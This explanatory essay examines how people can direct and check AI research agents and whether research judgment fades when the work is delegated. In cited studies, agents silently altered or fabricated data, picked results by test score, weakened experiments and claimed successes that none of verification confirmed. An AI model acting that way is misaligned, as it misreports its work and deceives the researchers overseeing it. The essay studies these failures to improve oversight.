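### What the AI reviewers could see

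It would be natural to conclude that judgment has to be present while the experiment is running. Choosing the traits and deciding when to drop an idea were part of the execution, and the agents did both badly. But an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same objections as the human experts:

| Subject of the criticism | Human expert | AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
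| Choice of personality traits | They appear hand-picked | They are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Measurement of traits | Weak and possibly circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Claim that no detector can work | A huge leap from a few failures | Six hand-designed statistics cannot establish this |
| Contribution of the detector paper | No original positive contribution | Weak, and mostly confirms what people already expected |

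This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave the fatal objections about the same weight as the minor ones, and both were too reassured by a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. A director who understood the objections could have told an agent to collect better data and start again, without running an experiment herself.

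It is less clear how much she could rely on the AI reviewer to raise them. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, mentions a study in which ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed automated review, but human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only two questions, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had no option to say that they had nothing worth publishing. The core team was already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have released the reviews and much of the underlying record so others can check their interpretation.

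The AI reviewer could also see the agents' weak choices, an advantage that a director can't take for granted. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing.

### When the paper leaves out the fault

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a research task and produce a finished paper. These systems' papers disclosed less. The researchers gave them an invented task so that the underlying models could not have memorised the answers. In this task, a program must work out a hidden rule from strings of coloured shapes.

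One test checked whether the systems chose suitable benchmarks. Each had to pick four of 20 datasets, which differed in difficulty and were listed in random order. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels when it was shown only the datasets. When it was also shown the best previous score on each, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. Someone reading a single paper would see four named datasets and have little reason to suspect either pattern.

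In another test, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels to see whether the agents cheated with the test data. With 30% reversed, even a program that had learned the true rule should score only about 70%. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the data, though it had not looked at the answers. In another run, it made up a dataset, apparently to save time. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 also replaced or cut down the data in several runs, and sometimes did not say so.

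Both systems also tended to choose which experiment to report partly by its score on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for the final evaluation. Luo and colleagues showed this by reversing the order of five experiments' test scores while leaving their training and validation scores unchanged. The systems then favoured experiments with high test scores and low training and validation scores. Readers could not detect this from a paper that contained only the chosen experiment.

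The researchers then used a language model to look for such faults. Given only the finished paper, the model was right about whether a fault was present 51% of the time, close to what guessing would achieve if half the papers were faulty. With the run logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The logs were especially useful for finding biased choices of benchmarks and results, and the code for finding faulty implementations. The study did not test how well people would do with the same records.

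This result fits the AI reviewer's success in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A reader can criticise a poor choice that the paper describes, such as using a handful of convenient traits. If the paper omits that the agent discarded part of the data, the reader needs the log or the code to find out. She doesn't have to run the experiment in either case.

Reading the records is a large job in itself. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system with "audit agents" that answer scientists' questions about what the system did, find the relevant code and reproduce results. In one case, the evidence of an error was in the record but scattered across separate experiments, so a director with access to the complete log could still miss it.

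### Experiments that run without testing the claim

An agent can also finish an experiment but change it so that it no longer answers the question. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce published experiments. The most common problem, at 53.3%, was that the agent did not complete the experiment. In another 20.0%, it quietly weakened the experimental procedure. For example, an agent that reached its computing limit might reduce the number of training steps so that the program could finish.

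The incomplete experiments are less dangerous to a director than the weakened ones, because she can see that something is missing. A weakened experiment ends normally and produces a number. If the original method needed 10,000 training steps and the agent ran only 1,000, she might mistake a low score for a null result. She could catch this by comparing the settings in the log with those in the original paper, as long as she or a checking agent knows which settings matter.

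Agents' own claims of success are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, cites an experiment in which an agent claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none. The agent's claims matched the verified results once the system required evidence before accepting them.

Some faults don't show up in an agent's log because they are tests the agent never ran. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-ended scientific problems. They scored 78–81% for work that a reader could trace from the data to the conclusion, but only 11–16% for testing their explanations against alternatives. They seldom tried a simple baseline or checked whether their analysis would report an effect in data that contained none. A director could follow every step of such a project and find each one correct. To notice the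 problem, she would have to know which tests were missing, as Schwartz did when he asked Claude for checks it had not run.

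## How is research judgment acquired, and does it fade without practice?

Schwartz could ask Claude for the missing checks because he had spent years doing similar calculations by hand. A physicist who directs agents from her first day will not have that experience. Whether that matters depends on how people acquire research judgment and what happens to it once they stop doing the work themselves.

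### Judgment as trained intuition

It makes sense to treat research taste mainly as an intuition that improves with feedback, though talent also plays a part. For example, a researcher guesses that an odd bump in a plot comes from a bug, and later she finds out whether she was right. After enough guesses, she starts to feel that a plot looks wrong before she can say why.

How fast a researcher's judgment improves depends on how soon she learns whether each guess was right. When she chooses the next experiment or reads a plot, she may find out within the hour or by the end of the week, so she could check several hundred guesses in a year. After choosing a research problem, she may wait two years for a result, and even then she may not know whether a failure came from a bad problem or bad luck. At that rate, she would get about fifteen results in a thirty-year career.

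Beginners often become very attached to an idea long before they can tell good ideas from bad ones. Seeing a few of their favourite ideas fail usually helps correct this.

A researcher can learn more from each result by writing down her prediction and her reasons beforehand. Suppose she expects a method to work because the training data are clean, and it works for some other reason. If she remembers only that she was right, she will trust clean data too much next time. She also needs explicit knowledge of how models and experiments work, which lets her explain a hunch and sometimes overrule it. She can get much of this knowledge from reading.

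The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting expert intuition, though Kahneman was known for studying experts' errors and Klein for studying firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. The expert's environment must contain regularities that a person could learn, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking stocks does not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

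Tactical judgment in AI research meets these conditions fairly well, at least when the code works. Strategic judgment meets them badly.

Feedback can also train a false intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions usually came true. A research director can make a similar mistake without noticing. If she gives her favorite ideas the most computing time and the most careful tuning, they will tend to win, and each win will strengthen her faith in her own taste.

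### What a mentor adds

A mentor can give a student feedback sooner than her own experiments can. If she asks whether to run experiment A or experiment B, she gets an answer in a minute, while the experiments might take a month. She learns more if she first predicts the mentor's answer and reasoning, then asks about any difference. When she is choosing a problem, feedback from her own work takes years, so a mentor may be almost the only quick source.

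The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates for her book *Scientific Elite* (1977). Many had worked under earlier laureates when they were young. They said they had learned facts and techniques from these masters, but that the masters' standards and sense of which problems mattered were more important. This suggests that research judgment can be learned from a master. However, outstanding students also sought out outstanding masters, who could choose whom they took on, so some of the laureates would probably have done well anywhere.

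Graduate programmes try to do the same for ordinary scientists. Students do useful work, but Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* points out that they are also meant to learn how to recognise a good question and find the right method for pursuing it. Even Ross King, an enthusiast for automation whose robot scientist Adam made discoveries about yeast, thinks people still need this ability. King (2026), *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that humans are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones and have a better tacit understanding of experiments.

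Mentors are imperfect teachers, though. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed barely more often than chance about which proposals were better, so a student who learns to predict her mentor perfectly may have learned only one person's preferences. She can also practice on papers by covering up the results and trying to predict them. This is good practice, but researchers publish successes far more often than failures, so she will see too few ideas that failed.

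Researchers also seem to learn less from other people's experience than from their own. A one-page description of an experiment leaves out most of what the researcher saw. Taste tends not to transfer well between fields. General habits such as curiosity and care carry over, but a researcher has to develop a sense of which results are surprising from the new field itself.

### More results, or better ones

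AI agents change both the amount of feedback and its quality. Suppose a researcher wants to learn whether changes to a model's training data succeed more often than changes to its design. She can test two ideas a week by hand, or ten with agents. The result of each test is "worked" or "didn't work", and some results are wrong because nobody caught a bug or a weak baseline.

Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, and assume that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If an idea of some kind truly succeeds with probability *p*, she will see it succeed with probability

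p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

So if the two kinds of idea truly differ by *d*, she will see an average difference of only *d*(1 − 2e). The number of results she needs to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. When both kinds succeed roughly half the time, the random variation stays about the same, and *N* results are therefore worth about

N(1 − 2e)²

results without errors. With invented error rates, her week looks like this:

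| How she works | Results per week | Wrong verdicts | Equivalent number of error-free results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 2 | 10% | 1.3 |
| With agents | 10 | 10% | 6.4 |
| With agents | 10 | 20% | 3.6 |
| With agents | 10 | 30% | 1.6 |
| With agents | 10 | 40% | 0.4 |

She learns faster with agents as long as less than about 32% of their verdicts are wrong. That allows for many errors, and a good agent might well make fewer than she does.

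But the formula counts only verdicts, and someone who runs an experiment usually learns more than whether it worked. She may also learn which part of the method mattered, or that the metric gives long answers higher scores. If she learns three things of equal value from each experiment she runs by hand, and one from each agent's report, her two experiments are worth 3.8 on the same scale. The agents then have to keep their errors below about 19%. Fuller reports would raise that limit again, so the trade-off depends partly on what she asks the agents to show her.

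Errors that fall mainly on one kind of idea are worse than random errors, because they don't average out. Suppose a researcher has agents test two kinds of idea that each succeed 60% of the time, but a length limit in the agents' shared code cuts some answers short and turns a third of one kind's successes into failures. She will see success rates of 60% and 40%. Each week of results will make her more certain of a difference that doesn't exist, and she will carry that intuition into her next project. She might have made the same mistake running the experiments herself, but she would have had more chances to come across an answer that stopped mid-sentence.

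Agents could also shorten the wait for feedback on strategic judgment, by showing a director in a month that an approach fails when her own team would have needed a year. They can't do much to shorten the wait after the experiments, while other researchers decide whether the result is useful to them.

### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Deskilling can mean that a newcomer never acquires an ability or that an expert loses one. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies both meanings to automated chemistry laboratories. Experienced chemists there can still draw on years of manual work, but young ones may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong. The paper is an opinion article and measures neither effect. The evidence about newcomers is better in programming.

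Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

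According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

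The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it deserves less weight than the overall result. Still, a director needs debugging skill to judge how likely it is that a null result comes from broken code.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they had used it:

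| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
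| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no assistant. The other twelve averaged 33%. Asking questions may protect learning, but these scores can't establish that, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Someone who is curious or already confident may ask better questions and also learn more. The 24% group may have been struggling before they turned to the assistant. The highest score is the average of only two people.

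The two highest scorers had the assistant write their code, as did the people who scored 39%. The main difference in the recordings is that the two then asked follow-up questions. Trying to understand the code may therefore matter more than how much of it a person writes, which is mildly encouraging for someone who plans not to write any.

The experiment also has limits that bear on research. The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the task, so the results can't show what participants remembered a month later. Participants were told to work as fast as possible. The quiz had right answers, unlike most decisions that call for research judgment. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with a chat assistant, because someone using an agent doesn't have to think about how to phrase each question, but they didn't test this.

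People may not know when they are skipping something useful. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth describes people who learned to identify painters' styles much better when the painters came in mixed order than when they studied one painter at a time. Yet 78% said that studying one at a time had worked as well or better. Requarth concludes that a scientist struggling with a page can't tell whether she is wasting time or hasn't understood her own idea. Shen and Tamkin's results are slightly more encouraging, since participants without the assistant reported that they had learned more, and they had. But it is easier to notice afterwards that work was instructive than to know during it which parts are worth doing yourself.

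### Alice and Bob

In his essay *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (March 2026), the astrophysicist Minas Karamanis extends the worry from an hour to a whole PhD. He invents two students, Alice and Bob, whose supervisor gives each a project that she could finish in a month or two but expects to take them a year. Alice reads papers pencil in hand, gets confused, and writes code that at first produces garbage. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, debug the code and write the article. Both publish one sound, ordinary paper, and the supervisor sees no difference between them in their weekly meetings.

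At the end of the year, Alice can tell from a plot that the normalisation is wrong, while Bob is still a beginner without the agent. Karamanis applies this contrast to Schwartz's project, which succeeded because Schwartz recognised what was wrong with a professional-looking draft. If Bob had been the supervisor, Karamanis writes, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known. He expects better models to let people supervise harder problems, but thinks the supervisor will still have to know what the answer should look like.

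Alice and Bob are hypothetical students whose outcomes Karamanis chose, so they are not evidence. Shen and Tamkin's results partly support him, because programmers who handed everything over to AI learned much less. The results also suggest that a student could let an agent write the code and still learn, by questioning the agent until she understands. Karamanis does not object to this. He uses agents himself, and says that his colleagues use them well because they learned the work first.

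His most interesting claim is that nobody can tell useful drudgery from useless drudgery in advance. A student may realise only three years later which afternoon of debugging taught her something about her data. Rahtz's experience fits this claim, since a slowdown that looked dull turned out to come from a real bug. But the hours he lost to CUDA versions probably did not improve his judgment. A student who gave an agent only the chores that looked useless would sometimes choose wrongly, but she would probably still learn far more than Bob.

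The least convincing detail is that the supervisor notices nothing all year. Karamanis worries about researchers who can't explain why a term in their equation has the sign it does, and a supervisor could ask Bob to explain one in any of their meetings.

She may have little reason to ask, because departments and funders count papers and Bob has as many as Alice. Karamanis says the system is working as designed. In *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them* (2026), a reply written with Claude, József Vass defends the tools but blames the system, so he and Karamanis disagree less than their titles suggest.

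A correspondence in Nature raises a different danger, that professors will delegate work to AI agents. University of Macau's *UM scholar publishes correspondence in Nature to address apprenticeship in AI era* (2026) summarises the argument by Tony Zhang Huiquan, a sociologist there, and a collaborator. Drawing on their own use of agents such as OpenClaw, they argue that when a professor gives an agent the basic tasks that junior researchers used to do, students have fewer tasks and fewer group meetings. The students then miss chances to weigh options, track down errors and watch an experienced person make decisions.

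By contrast, Call, Sanchez-Lanier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a research renaissance* that AI lowers the technical barriers that keep beginners from doing science and, with careful mentoring, gets them to scientific questions sooner. If so, a student might choose her first problem in her first year and have more time to find out whether she chose well. Neither article offers data on how students turn out, and both could be right about different laboratories. Much depends on whether professors spend any of the time they save with agents on their students.

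Some evidence suggests that AI widens what people attempt. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% of whom described doing work that had been beyond their reach. But a person can use an agent to produce work she can't assess. Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own output, so the developer has to provide the missing judgment.

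Agents could also bring senior scientists closer to the data than they have been in years, since many have left it to their students. A professor who would need two weeks to relearn the analysis code can now ask an agent for the raw measurements and twenty plots of them between two meetings. Because she has intuitions from her earlier work, she may also learn more from an hour with the plots than a beginner would.

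This is a reasonable hope, but the benefit depends on her opening the measurements and not just reading the agent's account of them, and there seems to be no count of how many senior scientists do. It could also reduce her students' training. A professor who explores the data with an agent may be doing work she would once have given to a student, who then misses the practice needed to succeed her, even if her own judgment stays sharp.

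### Experts who stop practising

An expert's judgment can go out of date without her forgetting anything, and in AI this happens even to people who run experiments every day. Losing the ability itself is a separate problem, and people who study automation have worried about it for longer.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that when designers automate routine work and leave people to watch for rare, serious failures, those people lose the skills they would need to step in, as Leonel da Silva and colleagues summarise it. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand, so the plants relied on skills the next generation would not have. Most of today's research directors are like those first supervisors, because they did experiments by hand before directing them.

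Her argument applies less well to research in one respect. A plant operator may have to take over within minutes, whereas a researcher who has forgotten how to write a training loop can take a week to relearn it. Getting worse at noticing that something is wrong would be more dangerous, because the researcher wouldn't know that there was anything to relearn.

A study of airline pilots suggests that manual and mental skills can decline differently. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put experienced pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they had seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds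 wandered more often when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. Inattention may be a cause, though the association doesn't prove it. If research is similar, a director might still be able to write code after five years without hands-on work, but have lost the habit of checking whether the numbers make sense.

The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the AI in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those in the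 three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas found per patient | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per patient | 0.062 | 0.063 |

If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though these are too rare for the study to rule out a moderate difference.

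The design can't show that AI caused the fall, because no group of doctors went without AI over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found the odds of detection 31% lower.

In her review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. She points out that it is unclear why some patients were examined without AI after it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, and doctors find less when they spend less time looking.

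Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like after 28 years of experience. They may instead have changed how they searched. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to point something out. A doctor who kept that habit when working without AI would miss more adenomas without having lost any skill. The study's figures fit either explanation, but the difference matters because people can probably correct a habit much faster than they can rebuild a lost skill.

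By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from AI over time. This is plausible because a system that marks growths a doctor has overlooked gives her the kind of quick feedback that trains intuition. She may be more likely to learn from the system, rather than come to depend on it, if she searches for growths before looking at its marks.

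Doctors also detect more adenomas while they are using AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill for that benefit if its AI never failed. A research director who relies on agents makes a similar trade, but it is a worse one if she is supposed to catch the agents' mistakes.

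### Has anyone measured the loss of research judgment?

No study appears to have tested whether researchers lose research judgment, or fail to acquire it, when they hand the experimental work to AI. On a related question, Requarth looked for direct evidence of what happens to working scientists who leave their writing to AI and found none. He doubts anyone will produce it, because nobody could randomly assign established scientists to write their own grant applications or have AI write them, and then follow their careers for ten years.

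The available studies test something closer to tactical than strategic judgment. A programmer who can't find the fault in a short piece of code will probably struggle to tell whether a null result is real, and a doctor who searches the screen less thoroughly resembles a researcher who skims the outputs. Neither study tests anything like choosing a problem to work on for the next two years, so arguments about whether that kind of judgment fades without practice rest on analogy.

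Some people in AI research feel less in control of their work. One Anthropic employee, for example, described feeling lost on days when everything broke. Such remarks can't show whether these people choose worse experiments than they used to, and someone whose judgment had slipped might not notice.

Fading judgment is hard to measure partly because the test has to be one that experienced researchers do well on to begin with. Predicting which of two ideas will perform better is unsuitable, because the experts tested by Wen, Si and colleagues did about as well as guessing, so their scores could hardly have dropped. Asking researchers to find faults planted in reports would probably work better. If a group now catches the fault in 65% of such reports, a laboratory would need about 170 judgments before a period without practice and 170 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%,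 assuming the judgments are independent. With thirty people, that is six reports each time per person. Detecting a fall to 60% would take nearly 1,500 judgments each time, or about 49 reports per person.

The harder part would be finding a group to compare them with that still runs experiments by hand. Without one, the laboratory would have the same problem as the Polish study, and such a group may be hard to maintain. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, on a task of about half an hour. The researchers would also need to be tested first before they stopped doing the work themselves, and for some of them it is already too late.

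## Which ways of working could keep people in contact with code and data?

A laboratory can try to prevent the loss of research judgment before anyone has measured it. Researchers have proposed several ways to bring people back to the code and data while agents do most of the work, but most of the support for these proposals comes from argument or from other professions. Yuichi Mori, a physician at the University of Oslo who co-wrote a study of deskilling among doctors, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

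### Keeping some steps manual

Richard Mitchell's "manual gates" are steps that an organisation could automate but leaves to people to keep them in practice. According to AInauten News' *AI Efficiency Could Cost Us the Next Generation of Experts* (2026), a summary of his essay, his team left such steps in the digital control system of an American nuclear plant. As Bainbridge warned, operators who only supervise lose their skills, and they tend to have to take over from the automation just when something has gone wrong.

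A researcher in an AI laboratory might score one evaluation a week herself. After an agent has run the model and saved its answers, she writes her own scoring script, decides how to handle broken answers, and calculates the percentage before looking at the agent's result. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) recommends this kind of parallel work, such as writing a first draft before reading the agent's. Doing the scoring herself keeps her in practice and can also expose hidden choices. If she gets 72% and the agent gets 80%, they have treated some of the answers differently, and she can find out which. If this takes four hours, it uses a tenth of a 40-hour week.

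Aviation is the nearest precedent. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload is low. The effect of this is hard to judge because airlines also rely on long training, simulator tests, checklists and accident investigations.

The advice may also target the skill that fades less without practice. Pilots in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position, than with flying by hand. A pilot who flies by hand with the map display on gets little practice at keeping track of position.

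Retyping a training loop probably exercises routine skill more than judgment. Requiring researchers to work by hand should do more good at steps where they have to make a decision, such as whether the baseline had a fair chance.

Gates also need safeguards so that researchers don't skip them for convenience. Zhang advises researchers to run regressions by hand sometimes, but Zhang's own software, scholar-skill, automatically sends every analysis to agents when the data are available, so users who want to stay in practice have to remember to run some analyses themselves.

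### Reproducing known results by hand

Requiring some steps to be done by hand can maintain a skill, but newcomers have to develop it first. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) recommend that early-career researchers carry out their methods and fix their own errors without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. They would generally let AI replicate published work, but think replicating it by hand is still valuable training.

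Reproducing a known result is good practice because failure is easier to interpret. Suppose a student's code has a 40% chance of being broken in a way that always returns a null result, and sound code detects a real effect 80% of the time and never reports a false one. If she tests a new idea with an even chance of working and finds nothing, the chance that her code is broken is 53%. If she finds nothing when reproducing an effect that certainly exists, the chance is 77%, or 93% if the effect is so strong that sound code finds it 95% of the time. She then knows to look for a bug, and can tell she has fixed it when the effect appears.

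Some practitioners say routine work teaches more than it seems to. A petroleum engineer writing in JPT, an industry magazine, says that running reservoir simulations and matching them to past production teaches young engineers to spot spurious or missing data. This is one person's experience, and the experiment by Shen and Tamkin is better evidence. Programmers who learned without AI outscored those who learned with it, most of all on debugging questions, though the participants weren't reproducing research.

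How long a reproduction takes depends on what the student reproduces. Rahtz needed eight months for one paper, so a student might learn more from twenty small results that each take a day or two. Reproducing results won't teach her to choose problems, because someone else has already chosen them.

A supervisor can't easily tell whether a student did the work herself. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that doctoral programmes test students' skills instead of policing their use of AI, for example by asking them to perform an analysis live or criticise an unfamiliar paper.

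Laboratories may also have too little reason to pay for the training. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, while firms hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them. A laboratory that trains someone for two years may lose her to a competitor that does no training. emptysqua.re's *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons* discusses a remedy modelled on Britain's apprenticeship levy, a tax that employers get back if they train juniors. The British levy is 0.5% of payroll, and the post suggests software firms would need a larger one.

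### Writing down a prediction first

Writing down a prediction before looking at a result takes much less effort, and it helps because a researcher can be surprised by a number only if she had some idea what it should be.

In the arithmetic test described earlier, she might write: "Direct answers 70%, written-out steps 75%, all 200 replies scored." The agent reports 80% for written-out steps, which is easy to accept because it is better than she expected. But because she also predicted the number of scored replies, she checks it and finds only 180. Predictions should therefore cover more than the headline score, such as the number of outputs counted, their average length and the baseline's score.

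Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to interpret their results before asking an AI for its reading, because seeing the AI's interpretation first can anchor their own, even when the AI is right. They cite a study of radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. They present the advice only as good practice, because nobody can check the order in which a researcher works in private. A laboratory could have its software withhold each result until the researcher enters a prediction, though she could still type the first number that came to mind.

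In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose extending the idea to agents through a central repository where every AI-generated hypothesis is registered in advance. This could help when an agent fits a hundred models and reports only one, a problem that a person's own predictions don't solve. A reader could look up the other 99, as long as the agent had to register each model separately.

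At two minutes each, fifty predictions a day would take 100 minutes, so a busy director would make them only for experiments that could change a decision. After a few hundred, she could see from her record whether her predictions were getting worse. A decline would give her a reason to check whether her judgment had worsened, but it wouldn't prove it, since the experiments might have become harder to predict.

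### Reading runs at random

A prediction won't help if the summary matches it for the wrong reason. A researcher has to read the run logs and raw outputs to catch this, and choosing runs at random keeps her from checking only those with disappointing results.

Suppose 5% of an agent's runs contain a consequential hidden choice, such as a filter that reverses the conclusion. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* random runs include at least one of these is

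1 − 0.95ⁿ.

Ten runs give a chance of about 40%, and she needs 45 runs to reach 90%. But this is only the chance that such a choice is somewhere in the logs she reads. If she recognises each one with probability *r*, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05*r*)ⁿ.

| Chance of recognising the choice | Finds one in 10 runs | Finds one in 45 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
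| 100% | 40% | 90% | 45 |
| 50% | 22% | 68% | 91 |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 460 |

Recognizing hidden choices takes skill because most of them look like ordinary code. For example, a line that skips replies without a final number looks like routine cleanup. To see a problem, the reader has to think of why a reply might have no number and work out how skipping it affects the score. Someone who once lost a week of work because of unfinished replies will do this almost automatically.

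Zhang calls the general problem a *verification gap* and argues that people can't reliably verify an output they did not help produce. For example, a researcher who has never hand-calculated a variance inflation factor (a measure of how far the explanatory variables in a regression overlap) can't judge whether an agent's check for overlap suits the data. This is too strong as a general rule, since the outside researchers who criticised the A-Lab's claims had not made its materials. Having done similar work before seems to matter more than having helped produce the output.

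Even the table is optimistic, because it assumes that each log gives the reader a fresh chance to spot the fault. If she has never heard of a type of fault, she will probably miss it every time. Suppose all the bad runs share one type of fault, and there is an even chance that she knows it. Reading 45 runs then gives her a 45% chance of finding it, and reading more can't raise that above 50%. Adding a second reader with different experience may help more than reading another hundred logs.

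Shared code causes a similar problem. If 45 runs from one project use the same filter, she learns little more about that filter by reading all of them than by reading one. She should therefore draw her sample from many projects.

If a researcher reads 45 independent runs and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident only that the rate of bad runs is below about 6.4%, even if she recognises every problem. At 500 runs a week, that could still mean about 32 bad runs. Reading runs at random is a good way to learn an agent's habits, but it doesn't show that any particular result is sound. If one experiment will decide whether to release a model, somebody should read that experiment's log.

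At 15 minutes per log, 45 logs take more than 11 hours. DeBardeleben points out that reviewing every step an agent takes would erase much of the advantage of using one. He also cites Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that the volume of agents' actions can overload the people overseeing them, until they approve actions routinely.

Better records would make logs quicker to review. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* (2026) proposes that researchers record consequential choices, rejected alternatives and human overrides as the work happens. A director could read a page of these in a few minutes. But if an agent writes the page, it will list only the choices it identifies as consequential, so she should still read some complete logs.

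Another AI system could also read all 500 logs and pass the suspicious ones to her. Luo and colleagues tested such a system, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time even with the logs and code, so she would need to sample the runs it cleared as well as those it flagged.

### Delegating only what can be specified

A laboratory could avoid some of this checking by giving agents only tasks that people can fully specify. Zhang sorts tasks by how far explicit rules can describe them and how much tacit knowledge they require. Zhang would delegate literature synthesis and running analyses, delegate the choice of method and its code with oversight, and keep theory and judgments about the field for people. Every stage of a project includes some tasks to delegate and some to keep, so a person can't simply take the design and leave the analysis to an agent. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation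 Work for Social Scientists*, also favours narrow delegation and recommends tools built for particular scientific tasks over general systems meant to replace scientists.

Citation checking in Scholar-skill is a good example of a well-specified task. Before drafting a paper, Scholar-skill builds a list of references that it has confirmed are in the researcher's library, and it may cite only those. After drafting, it checks every citation against the list. A reference is either on the list or not, so a researcher who delegates this check gives up very little judgment.

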